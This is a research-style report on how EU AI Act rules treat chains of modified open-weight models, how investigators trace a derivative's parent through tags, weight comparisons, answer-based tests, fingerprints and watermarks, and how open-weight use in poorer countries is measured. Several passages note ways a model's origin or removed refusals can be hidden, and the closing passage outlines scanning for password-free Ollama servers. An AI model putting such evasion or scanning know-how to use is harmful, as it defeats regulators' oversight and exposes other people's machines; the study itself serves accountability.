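The software firm in Dar es Salaam might start from Sunflower, which supports Swahili, instead of directly from Qwen 3. It would train Sunflower further on questions about medicines and perhaps compress it for the clinic's computer. Alibaba, Sunbird and the firm would all have shaped the model the clinic uses.

The guidelines compare each modification with "the original model" but don't specify which model that is after several modifications. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the training compute of the version it receives. The final model has had 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2 times, the compute of the first, yet no company has passed the threshold for becoming a new provider. If each company instead adds 30% of the first model's compute, they add 90% in total, and again none becomes a new provider.

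Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises modifiers to keep track of their changes in case small ones add up to a new model. A company can track its own changes, but it cannot easily track those made by strangers who modified the model earlier, and it has no control over those who modify it later.

A chain can also take a model past the threshold for systemic risk without making anyone its provider. If a company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴, the total is above 10²⁵, but the addition is less than a third of the original compute. This can happen with any original model trained with more than 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An earlier AI Office proposal would have covered this case. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, it would have presumed a modifier to be a provider if the compute for the original model and the modification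 together exceeded the threshold. The final guidelines have no such test for modifiers.

Merging models raises a similar difficulty. The Commission counts the compute behind all the merged weights when it assesses whether the resulting model has systemic risk. But merging itself uses almost no compute, so under the one-third rule the person who merged the models would not be a provider.

These gaps matter less in practice than they might seem to, because adding 30% to the training of a large model is very expensive and the steps in a typical chain use little compute. A hundred modifications the size of Sunflower's would use 0.4% of the one-third limit for Qwen3-14B. A rule that added up compute along the chain would therefore still miss nearly all such chains, even though a hundred rounds of tuning could change most of the original model's behaviour.

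### Why a lower threshold would not help much

To include Sunflower, the Commission would have to lower its threshold from a third of the original compute to about one part in 75,000. The lower threshold would also cover a great many other developers. In *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, Simmons & Simmons expects thousands of modified general-purpose models in the EU, if not more. Munga (2026) reports in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that Qwen models alone have more than 150,000 derivatives on Hugging Face.

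For Sunbird, whose Hugging Face page lists 12 team members, the hardest duty would probably be the copyright policy. The team relied on out-of-print books because so little text in these languages exists online, and such books are often still in copyright. Sunbird might need a European lawyer to determine whether it could use them. It could avoid the problem by excluding the EU, but then Ugandans living there would lose a lawful way to use the model. Large companies have so far given most of these languages little attention, so a rule that discouraged Sunbird would leave their speakers with few alternatives.

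The benefit would be small, because a copyright policy and a training summary would not show whether Sunflower had lost any of Qwen 3's refusals. An anonymous uploader who removes refusals on purpose would probably ignore the requirement, so the burden would fall mainly on developers who already behave responsibly.

This objection is strong against a lower compute threshold but weaker against placing any duties at all on small modifiers. Sunbird would need only an hour or two to name the parent model, describe the change and say whether anyone repeated the safety tests, and it already does most of this voluntarily. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. If so, raising or lowering the threshold would not fix the underlying problem.

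### What happens to licences and safety information

When the modifier has no duty to write new documents, users depend on those the original developer supplied and the modifier passed on. Original developers often supply little. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a paper published in August 2026, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that January.

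| What the model came with | Models out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 |
| A stated licence | 425 |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 |
| An acceptable-use policy | 106 |

The figure for safety information may be too high. The researchers searched for safety keywords, including ordinary words such as "capabilities" and "security", so a match does not mean that a card reports a safety test. They also found that popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. Documentation depended mostly on the developer, and cards from Meta and Google contained more of the safety keywords than cards for Qwen models.

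The study did not follow documents from parent models to derivatives, so it does not show how often information is lost. For example, Sunbird AI names Qwen3-14B as the base model for Sunflower, keeps the Apache licence and describes Sunflower's training data. It also warns that Sunflower may invent facts and should not be the sole basis for medical decisions. However, Sunflower's page does not mention Alibaba's usage policy or any safety tests of Qwen3-14B.

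Sunbird could easily have missed Alibaba's policy for Qwen, which restricts high-risk uses. The researchers found no reference to it in the model cards or licences. The firm in Dar es Salaam, another step down the chain, would be even less likely to learn of it. The policy might not bind either of them. The Apache licence gives broad rights to use and modify a model, and the researchers doubt that a separate policy can take those rights back, especially if users never agreed to it.

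Restrictions are more likely to pass down the chain of modified models when they are written into the licence. Meta writes them into the Llama licence, and DeepSeek did the same in the licence for its non-distilled models. DeepSeek's distilled models come under both the permissive MIT licence and the terms of the underlying Qwen or Llama model, so a user has to read two licences to find out what is allowed. Yuskeselieva reported that most models labelled with a permissive licence on Hugging Face lack even the required licence text.

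Under EU law, a releaser that wants the open-source exemption may require derivatives to carry the same licence terms, but it does not have to. It may also let modifiers publish their versions under different terms or sell them as closed products.

A developer that changes its base model may also change the conditions that apply to its users. Munga reports that Sunbird used Google's Gemma for newer work because the smaller Gemma models need less computing to run, fit on phones and can be trained to handle speech as well as text. The Gemma models in the August study came with a list of prohibited uses. Sunbird still uses Qwen too, and its *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B* describes a preview version for 67 African languages.

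Safety information raises a different problem because, even if it is passed on, it may no longer be accurate after a model is modified. If Sunbird had copied a report on Qwen3-14B's refusals into its own model card, the report would have described the model before Sunbird changed it. The researchers propose a safety card whose results apply to only one release. Anyone who fine-tunes the model would have to update or replace the card, record the parent model and the changes, and test again for lost safeguards. The researchers also suggest that platforms automatically pass information about a model's ancestry to its derivatives. This would help developers who want to be accurate, but someone who wants to hide a model's origin could still leave out the parent model.

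Asking users to agree to a use policy before they download a model would make the policy more likely to be legally binding. Sunbird already has a way to do this. According to Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B-FP4A16*, users must accept conditions on Hugging Face before downloading that compressed version. But the request appears only on the download page, so someone who copies the files from a colleague's memory stick never sees it.

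## Identifying which model a derivative came from

If researchers discovered that Qwen3-14B gives wrong doses for a common malaria drug, a health regulator would want to find every product built on it, including those whose makers never mention Qwen. The regulator could start with what each model's uploader declared, then test the model's weights or answers and look for any marks that the original developer embedded before release.

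### Parent tags

The quickest check requires only the model's public page. Uploaders on Hugging Face can add a tag that names the parent model, such as "base_model:Qwen/Qwen3-14B". The platform uses these tags to draw a model tree that links each model to its parents and children. Sunbird added the tag for Sunflower, so its tree links it directly to Alibaba's model.

Uploaders supply the tag themselves and can leave it out or get it wrong. It usually names only the nearest parent. If the firm in Dar es Salaam fine-tuned Sunflower and published the result, its tag would name Sunflower, and the investigator would have to follow the tags back to Qwen3-14B, which wouldn't work if one were missing. Products that nobody uploads, such as Cursor's Composer 2, have no tag.

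### Why counts of Qwen derivatives disagree

Most published counts of derivatives rely on these tags. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen models, or more than 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the count at 151,448 by August and growth at roughly 180 to 210 new derivatives a day over the first seven months of the year.

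Alibaba's own figure is about twice as high. In a statement to Rai (2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*), the company claimed more than 300,000 derivatives of over 460 open models. Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table, gives a breakdown by type, and its total falls between the March and August counts.

| Qwen derivatives | Who counted | What the count includes |
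|---|---|---|
| More than 113,000 | Hugging Face, March 2026 | Derivatives of the Qwen family |
| 134,553 | Hugging Face, monthly table | 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tuned models, 9,564 quantised models and 1,761 others |
| 151,448 | Hugging Face, August 2026 | Qwen-based models on its own platform |
| More than 200,000 | Hugging Face, March 2026 | Every model that tags Qwen |
| More than 300,000 | Alibaba, August 2026 | No published definition |

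Part of the gap between Alibaba's and Hugging Face's counts probably comes from models on other platforms. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, describes 151,448 as the number "on Hugging Face alone", and Alibaba can also count models on its own platform, ModelScope. A looser definition could account for much of the rest, since counting every model that tags Qwen nearly doubled Hugging Face's March figure.

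Even Hugging Face's own figures are slightly inconsistent. If 210 derivatives were added each day, the total would have grown from 113,000 in mid-March to about 145,000 by mid-August, some 7,000 below the August report's figure. The March data may have been older than the article, or the method may have changed.

The type of derivative matters even more. Adapters, which are small add-on files, make up 70% of Qwen's total in the monthly table. Qwen has 1.8 times as many derivatives as Google with adapters included, but only 12% more without them (about 40,000 to 36,000). The table shows no merged models for any developer it lists, although people do publish them, so it must either leave them out or count them under another heading.

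*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of how widely people use open models, applies stricter filters. It counts a derivative only if its tag names one of about 1,500 prominent models and people have downloaded it more than five times. It also excludes models merely repackaged to run on a personal computer, in formats such as GGUF and MLX. By this measure, Qwen models were the parents of 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. Some junk still gets through the filters, and Lambert and Brand attribute an odd jump in June 2024 mostly to spam.

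Excluding re-packaged files makes sense when the goal is to learn what developers choose to build on, because one popular model can have dozens of such copies, none of which involves new development. A health regulator would need to include them, because a clinic with an ordinary computer is most likely to run a re-packaged file, and if the original model gives wrong doses, the copy will too.

Republished copies can also make a derivative's origin harder to trace. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions of other developers' models, was the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August report. A developer who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may name Unsloth as the parent, so a count of Qwen's direct descendants would leave out the new model.

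### Comparing the weights

If the tag is missing or doubtful and the investigator has both models' files, comparing the weights gives the strongest evidence. A model's weights start as random numbers, and traces of those numbers remain long afterwards. A fine-tuned model keeps the traces from the model it was built on, while a model trained from scratch has different ones, even if it learned from the same text.

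Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, turn this into a test called MDIR. It usually needs only one part of each model, the table of embeddings, which holds a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-0.5B, each row has 896 numbers. The test has four steps:

1. Take the tokens that both models know and line up their rows in two tables, E and E′.
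2. Calculate the rotation that brings one table as close as possible to the other. This rotation, Ũ, is itself a table of 896 by 896 numbers. If one model descends from the other, hardly any rotation is necessary, so Ũ has values near 1 along its diagonal and near 0 elsewhere.
3. Find the ordering of the 896 positions, P, that fits Ũ best, and add up the 896 values of Ũ that it selects. This sum is the test statistic, c = Tr(PŨᵀ). Its maximum is 896.
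4. Convert the sum into a p-value, the probability of so close a match between unrelated models. The formula is p ≈ n! × exp(−c²/2), where n is 896.

The null hypothesis is that the models are unrelated, in which case Ũ is equally likely to be any rotation or reflection. The exponential term is then roughly the chance that one particular ordering would fit this well. Multiplying by n!, the number of possible orderings, corrects for having picked the best one.

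That correction is enormous, since 896! is about 10²²⁵⁸. The sum therefore has to exceed about 102, or 11% of its maximum, to count as evidence, and above that level the p-value falls very quickly. Zhang and Goldstein gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a new vocabulary with blank embeddings and continued its training. The sum was 94.5 after 1.6 billion tokens, which is not significant, and 179.6 after 3.3 billion, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

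Such a p-value rules out only coincidence, and only if unrelated models behave as the null hypothesis assumes. It is not the chance that an accusation is wrong, because an accusation could also be wrong if a file was mislabelled or if two models happened to start from the same random numbers, since the test treats such models as related.

The error rates on known models are easier to interpret. On LeaFBench, a public collection of related and unrelated models, MDIR detected 100% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Two other methods that read only the weights detected 99.2% and 94.3%. Two methods that also need to run the models detected 63.4% and 37.4%.

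Zhang and Goldstein then tested 25 more models and identified every known relationship among them. The derived models included two small Llama 3.2 models that Meta had made by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and a larger Qwen model that Alibaba had expanded from a smaller one. The method can also match individual layers, and it showed that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by its last 24, as SOLAR's developers had stated. Adding random noise to the embeddings ruined a model's performance well before it hid the relationship.

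Comparing weights can also identify a model's origin after long retraining. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B and identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training after Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. The tests still clearly linked it to Llama 2, even though the EU's compute rule would treat a single modifier who did that much training as the provider of a new model.

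Zhu and colleagues also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starting points, and their tests correctly showed no relationship between the two. In a real dispute, the tests confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B. The exact p-values are valid only if nobody has disguised the model. A second test does not give exact p-values, but it also worked on models that the researchers had altered to hide their origin, and it could identify the layers that two otherwise different models shared.

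Distillation is the main gap in tracing models by comparing weights. A small model that starts from random weights and learns only from a larger model's answers inherits none of the larger model's weights, so Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent. For DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen, a weight comparison would correctly identify Qwen but would not detect R1, whose answers they learned from.

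These tests also can't show which model in a family was derived from which. A regulator could learn from MDIR that Sunflower, Qwen3-14B and the firm's medicines assistant are all related, but not that the firm started from Sunflower. The regulator would have to establish that from upload dates and the firm's own records.

More recent work distinguishes degrees of relationship between models. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) measure the overall size of the weights in each layer and compare how it rises and falls from layer to layer in two models. Across more than 110 pairs, this distinguished unrelated models, siblings such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and models with a common parent. Earlier methods often confused siblings with unrelated models. Recognising siblings matters to a regulator because a fault in Alibaba's training data could appear in every size of Qwen3,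 even where one size did not start from another's weights. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports a similarly clear separation using just one type of weight table.

### Testing a model through its answers

An investigator who can reach a model only through a website or an API has to rely on its answers. Some services also report the probability the model assigned to each word, which gives the investigator more to compare, but many return only text.

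A model's answers are weaker evidence of its origin because unrelated models can behave alike. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origins gave nearly identical replies to many open-ended prompts. A test therefore has to establish how much agreement is normal between unrelated models.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether a suspect model derives from a supposed parent by using control models, comparable models that are clearly not ancestors of the suspect. The test gives every model the same short, unpredictable prompts and records the next word each one produces. The null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with its supposed parent no more often than with a control.

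Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the medicines assistant agrees with Qwen3-14B 520 times and with the closest control 400 times. In a standard test for comparing two proportions, the difference is 5.4 standard errors, far too large to be chance. If it agreed with Qwen3-14B only 430 times, the difference would be 1.4 standard errors, and a gap that large occurs by chance about one time in eleven. The assistant has to agree with the parent significantly more often than with every control, and the test's threshold gets stricter as the number of controls grows, to keep the overall risk of a chance result below 5%.

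Among more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the test found 80 to 90% of the relationships that existed, and 90 to 95% of those it reported were real. The 5% limit covers only errors due to chance. Two medical models from different developers may agree because they learned from the same textbooks, and that agreement would look like a sign of derivation when compared with general-purpose controls. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only experiments can measure such errors. The largest models they tested had 4 billion parameters, fewer than a third as many as Qwen3-14B.

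A newer test relies on mistakes. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, borrow the name from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars work out which copy came from which by the variants they share. Stemma works as follows:

1. Give the suspected parent 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public exam set, each with its four options in four different orders.
2. Keep the questions that it gets wrong in the same way whatever the order, and with a clear preference for that answer. Discard those where an unrelated model tends to choose the same wrong answer.
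3. Put the best 40 questions to the suspect, again in four orders, which makes 160 queries.
4. Calculate the share of the 160 replies that match the parent's answers. A reply that names none of the options counts as a mismatch.

In one example, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent, Qwen2.5-7B, on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba trained separately, matched the parent on 10, the number expected from guessing. On 40 random questions, the chat version matched on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21, a much less useful gap.

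Zhang and colleagues tried Stemma on 56 public models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Falcon and OLMo families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested 770 pairs of models, 98 of which were related, including through fine-tuning, merging, compression and distillation. With a threshold allowing 1% false positives, Stemma detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). Four rival tests, including that of Nikolić and colleagues, detected between 7% and 19%.

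The rivals scored low partly because the trial often built a model's profile with one prompt format and tested the suspect model with another, as would happen with real products. When every model received the same plain format, the best rival found 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%. Stemma's main advantage is that it tolerates differences in how models are prompted and set up. In a separate trial with varied instructions, settings and added documents, it found 93.5% of related pairs, again at 1% false positives.

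Stemma has no formal null hypothesis, unlike the test with control models. Its 1% false-positive rate comes from counting errors on 672 unrelated pairs, where 1% means at most six errors. With so few errors, the true rate could easily be twice as high. The trial also included no suspect models adapted to evade the test, and no models close to Composer 2 in size.

The test could also fail on a medicines assistant. If the firm had instructed it to discuss only medicines, it might refuse most exam questions. Each refusal would count as a mismatch, so the test would find no match whichever model the product was built on.

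### Marks that developers plant before release

A developer that expects copying can train its model to give set replies to certain unusual questions. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that only models from the same lineage should reproduce these replies consistently, so a suspect model that gives enough of them is probably a derivative. The investigator needs only the developer's secret questions and a way to put them to the suspect model.

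A model sometimes carries such a mark by accident. Zhang and Goldstein recall a dispute over the model Llama3-V where the revealing questions were about rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones, which few models would have learned to read independently.

Planted marks can't identify the descendants of a model that is already public without them, such as an unmarked Qwen3-14B. A regulator also needs the developer's cooperation, and a developer that reveals its questions in court may not be able to use them again. Distillation would probably not pass on the mark, since a student model trained only on ordinary answers would have no examples of the secret ones to learn from.

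A watermark in the output helps to show which model wrote a text when the investigator has only the text, such as a leaflet or a forwarded message. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, then slightly favours one half. Ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7. A text with 140 would almost certainly carry the watermark. A 15-word answer about a dose would be too short to tell, because about one in 57 ordinary answers of that length would contain 12 or more favoured words by chance.

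A company that runs a closed model can add the watermark on its own servers. People who download an open-weight model run it with their own software, which doesn't have to add one. Developers can try to build the watermark into the weights, but Tse and colleagues report that both watermarks and planted fingerprints are harder to maintain in open-weight models than in models served through an API. They conclude that nobody can enforce the labelling of content from open-weight models. A watermark may therefore help to identify honest or careless users, but an investigator can infer almost nothing from its absence.

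### Screening 100,000 models

Error rates that look small in a trial can be serious when a regulator searches a whole platform. Suppose it screens 100,000 models for descendants of one family, and 2% of them really are descendants. With Stemma's rates of 87.8% true positives and 1% false positives, the results would be:

| | Descendants | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,756 | 980 | 2,736 |
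| Not flagged | 244 | 97,020 | 97,264 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

More than a third of the flagged models would not be descendants. A more sensitive test would hardly help, because even one that found all 2,000 descendants would still flag 980 unrelated models. There are so many false alarms because so many of the models tested are unrelated.

For 95% of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1%. A trial with 672 unrelated pairs cannot show that a test is that accurate, because even a rate of 0.1% would produce fewer than one false positive on average. The high share of correct results that Nikolić and colleagues report would not carry over either, because most of the models they tested had a parent among the candidates.

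Searching for the descendants of a single model is even harder. In the monthly table, Qwen's 134,553 derivatives are spread across 271 base models, an average of about 500 each. Hugging Face has listed nearly 3 million models, so the descendants of one base model would probably make up less than 0.1% of them. At 0.1%, the same screening of 100,000 models would flag 88 correctly and 999 falsely.

The regulator can do much better by combining methods. Querying 100,000 models at Stemma's 38 seconds each would take one processor about 44 days, not counting downloads. The regulator could then compare the weights of the 2,736 models that Stemma flagged, where their files are public. If this second test also had a 1% false-positive rate, and its errors were independent of Stemma's, only about ten of the 980 false alarms would remain. The regulator could instead start by comparing weights, which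 would also catch descendants that Stemma missed.

That second check isn't available for products that run only on a company's servers, and false alarms are most damaging for those products. Zhang and colleagues warn that a wrong claim can cause legal and reputational harm, and that nobody should base enforcement on a Stemma score alone. A flag would still justify asking the company which model it uses and requesting the files or purchase records that would confirm the answer.

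## Measuring how much open-weight models are used in lower-income countries

Tests that trace a model's origin start from a product somebody has already found, so they don't measure how many people in Tanzania or Bangladesh use open-weight models. No organisation counts those people directly. A regulator has to rely on indirect evidence, mostly from companies that see part of the traffic.

| Instrument | What it counts | What it misses | Does it locate the user? |
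|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads | Requests for a model's files | What happens after the download, and copies from elsewhere | No |
| OpenRouter token shares | Text that models process for OpenRouter's customers | Other hosting companies and all local use | No |
| Microsoft's telemetry | Windows users who visit certain AI services, scaled up to the population | Local models and most products built on a model | Yes, by country or group of countries |
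| Scientific papers | Papers whose authors used a model in their research | Everything outside published research | Only the author's institution, if known |
| Internet scans | Model servers that answer requests from strangers | Secured and offline computers | No, only the server |
| Developer surveys | Developers who report using a model | The people who use their products | Yes, but only the developer |

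### Downloads from Hugging Face

Lambert and Brand also track Hugging Face downloads of the 1,500 or so language models whose derivatives they count. Hugging Face gave them monthly figures for the leading developers from November 2023 to July 2025, and since then their own software has recorded the totals every day. They count any request for a model's files as a download, whether it comes from a person or a program.

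By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in summer 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million downloads, almost twice as many as Meta's Llama.

These regions are where the developers have their headquarters. When the software firm in Dar es Salaam downloads Qwen3, the Chinese total rises by one, just as it would if the firm were in Chicago. The 1.15 billion downloads therefore cannot show whether people in lower-income countries prefer Chinese models, or use open-weight models much at all. Hugging Face could estimate downloads by country from the internet addresses of requests, and a duty to disclose that estimate would help regulators. However, a Tanzanian firm that rents a server in Germany would still count as German.

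The download figures are more useful for showing which model sizes to look for. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion account for a third. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads in total, about as many as all the tracked models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Most of the EU's safety duties do not apply to models this small.

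Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Suppose Tanzania's health ministry downloads Qwen3-8B once, copies it to its own servers and offers it to two million people. A software company in another country has an automatic test, known as a test pipeline, that fetches the same model afresh every night. After a year the count looks like this:

| | Downloads | People served |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 1 | 2,000,000 |
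| Test pipeline | 365 | 0 |
| Total | 366 | 2,000,000 |

The company's testing pipeline accounts for 99.7% of the downloads but serves no users. If the company stopped testing, the model would seem far less popular, even though nobody had lost access to it. If the ministry signed up another two million people, the download count would not change. Dividing users by downloads gives about 5,500 people per download, a ratio that is wrong for both organisations and would be useless for estimating use elsewhere.

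Lambert and Brand acknowledge both kinds of error. They note that automated requests particularly inflate the figures for small models, since programmers often test their software on the smallest model of a given design. They removed unusual spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from later data. The Chinese lead grew from 23 million to 428 million downloads after July 2025, so some of the increase may be automated traffic.

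The overall direction is probably right, because Chinese models' share of new derivatives and of hosted use rose over the same period. Lambert and Brand find that the available measures of use correlate strongly. But this only helps rank models by worldwide popularity, and a country's regulator also needs to know how many people in that country use them.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's records of hosted models measure use more directly. They count the tokens each model processes, so a model that someone downloads but never runs is not counted. However, the records would not include the use by the ministry in the example, because it runs the model itself.

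In the OpenRouter data that Lambert and Brand analysed, Chinese models' share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek had 31.1% that month and the phone maker Xiaomi 27.2%, while Meta had fallen from a peak of 37.4% to zero. Qwen leads in downloads but not in OpenRouter tokens, perhaps because people run small models on their own machines and pay a hosting company only for large ones.

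These percentages are shares of the ten most-used open models each month. Meta's share is zero because none of its models made the top ten, though people may still have used them. The calculation excludes closed models, so the shares do not measure how much of OpenRouter's traffic goes to open-weight models.

Total traffic is also hard to interpret. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) put it at roughly 25 trillion tokens a day in November. That is about 25 times Yuskeselieva's figure of over 30 trillion a month, so either traffic grew that much within the year or the two figures measure different things. Even growth on that scale would not necessarily mean many more users. A programmer's AI agent might use 10 million tokens in a day, as many as 20,000 patients each asking one question that uses 500 tokens.

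OpenRouter presumably has its customers' billing addresses, but its monthly rankings don't include locations. A billing address would show only where the paying business is, which may be Delaware even if its users are in Nairobi.

### Microsoft's estimate of AI users

Microsoft produces the widest set of estimates by country. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the method, which starts from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to Microsoft if their owners allow it. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI, in four main steps:

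1. Calculate the share of Windows users who visit any of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. This leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of use in a month.
2. Multiply by a factor between 0.1 and 1 that reflects how many computers and tablets the country has per person of working age. The country with the fewest gets 0.1.
3. Estimate the share who use AI on phones by multiplying the result by the country's ratio of phone to computer web traffic.
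4. Add the computer and phone shares, and subtract an estimate of the people who use both.

Suppose that in the country with the fewest computers, 20% of Windows users visit AI services and phones produce three times as much web traffic as computers. The computer share is 20% × 0.1, or 2%, and the phone share is three times that, or 6%. Adding the two shares and subtracting an overlap of 0.12% gives about 7.9%.

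The 0.1 in this calculation is a minimum that Misra and colleagues chose to avoid unrealistically low results for countries with very few computers. With a factor of 0.03, the estimate would be 2.4%. Three quarters of the estimate before the adjustment for overlap comes from phones, which Microsoft's telemetry does not measure. The method assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their internet use, which Misra and colleagues say is difficult to check. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the poorest countries.

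Many of these countries also lack their own estimate. Microsoft groups countries that have few people or little data and gives every country in the group the same figure. Tanzania's 6.37% is an average for eight East African countries, including Uganda, Ethiopia and Somalia. Nigeria and Ghana both have 8.71%. Kenya (7.83%), Bangladesh (6.47%) and India (14.23%) have their own figures.

To study demand, Misra and colleagues also divided each country's figure for AI use by the share of its people who have internet access. This raised Zambia's figure from 12% to 34% and Pakistan's from 10% to 33%, which they take as a sign that lack of access holds back AI use more than lack of interest does. But the same calculation gives Burundi, which has very few internet users, a rate of 55% among people online, close to Singapore's 61%. The 55% is almost certainly an error caused by using the East African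 average as Burundi's starting figure.

Microsoft has published several editions of its report on AI adoption, including *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The latest figures, published in September, appear in 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft's "Global South" includes more than the lower-income countries.

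| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The direction of change is more reliable than the levels, because a constant error in the phone adjustment would affect every edition in the same way. None of these figures separates open-weight models from closed ones.

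### What the DeepSeek figure measures

In its January 2026 edition, Microsoft separately estimated the use of one developer of open-weight models, DeepSeek. It estimated that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions, and attributed this to DeepSeek's free chatbot, which needs no credit card, and to promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei. It also put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia.

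The African estimate is hard to use. Microsoft gives no separate method for it, though DeepSeek is among the services in the telemetry. Microsoft also doesn't define the "other regions", which presumably exclude China, since no region could have two to four times China's 89%. It gives only a ratio, without DeepSeek's share in those other regions. If that share were 5%, the African share would be 10 to 20%, but if it were 1%, the African share would be only 2 to 4%. The telemetry is thin for much of Africa, and Misra and colleagues warn that it is also incomplete for Russia, Iran and, in part, China. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since its Copilot assistant competes with DeepSeek's.

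The May 2026 edition did not update the estimate, so the ratio describes 2025 at best. DeepSeek has since released new models, and its competitors have changed their free services.

Even a precise figure would only measure visits to DeepSeek's chatbot, a hosted service that DeepSeek controls just as OpenAI controls ChatGPT. The public can also download many of DeepSeek's models, but someone in Dar es Salaam who uses the chatbot is still using the hosted service.

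A hosted service has an operator that a law can bind, at least in principle. If the health ministry runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, the ministry is the operator, and Microsoft's telemetry does not count the ministry's two million users as DeepSeek users. If a pharmacist runs a small DeepSeek model on a laptop, the pharmacist may be the only operator. A high figure for DeepSeek in Africa could therefore mean that one company in Hangzhou handles most of the queries, which would be easier to regulate than thousands of people running their own copies.

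### Models in scientific papers

Researchers usually name the models they use, so their published papers show whether they chose open-weight or closed ones. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the full text of 21 million papers for the names of language models. Classifiers then removed false matches, such as "solar" meaning sunlight, and papers that only mentioned a model or used one for writing help. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

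About 40% of these papers used a single family of models. Dunivin treats them as the best evidence of what researchers choose, because papers that compare many models include both open and closed models by design. Among the single-family papers from 2026, 44.0% used an open-weight model. Qwen was used in 22.0%, Llama in 8.6% and DeepSeek in 3.0%. The share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026.

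Dunivin groups authors by their links to China, not by their country's income, so the results do not show what researchers in lower-income countries use. They do show that worldwide totals can mislead. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of the 2026 papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model. Among papers with no visible link to China, 9.2% used a Chinese open-weight model and 18.5% used one from elsewhere. That order is the reverse of the one in Lambert and Brand's download totals, where Chinese models lead.

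Dunivin has published the data, so someone could sort the papers by the income level of their authors' countries. The result would probably understate the use of open-weight models, because papers that use them are more likely to lack information on the authors' countries. Only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026 include this information. The open-weight share for 2026 is 35.8% among papers with enough information for the analysis of authors, compared with 44.0% in the full set.

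A university in Kampala may publish only a few papers involving open-weight models each year, often long after the work was done. These papers can help a regulator find local experts and learn which models those experts know, but they can't be used to estimate how many clinics or farmers use one.

### Scans for exposed servers

Internet scans are the only instrument here that can detect open-weight models running on other people's machines. Most look for Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own computer. A scan works as follows:

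1. The scanner sends a short request to a large number of internet addresses, usually on port 11434, the numbered channel that Ollama normally uses.
2. If Ollama answers, the scanner asks for a list of the models installed. Ollama requires no password, so it supplies their names, sizes and types of compression.
3. The scanner looks up which country and network company each address belongs to.

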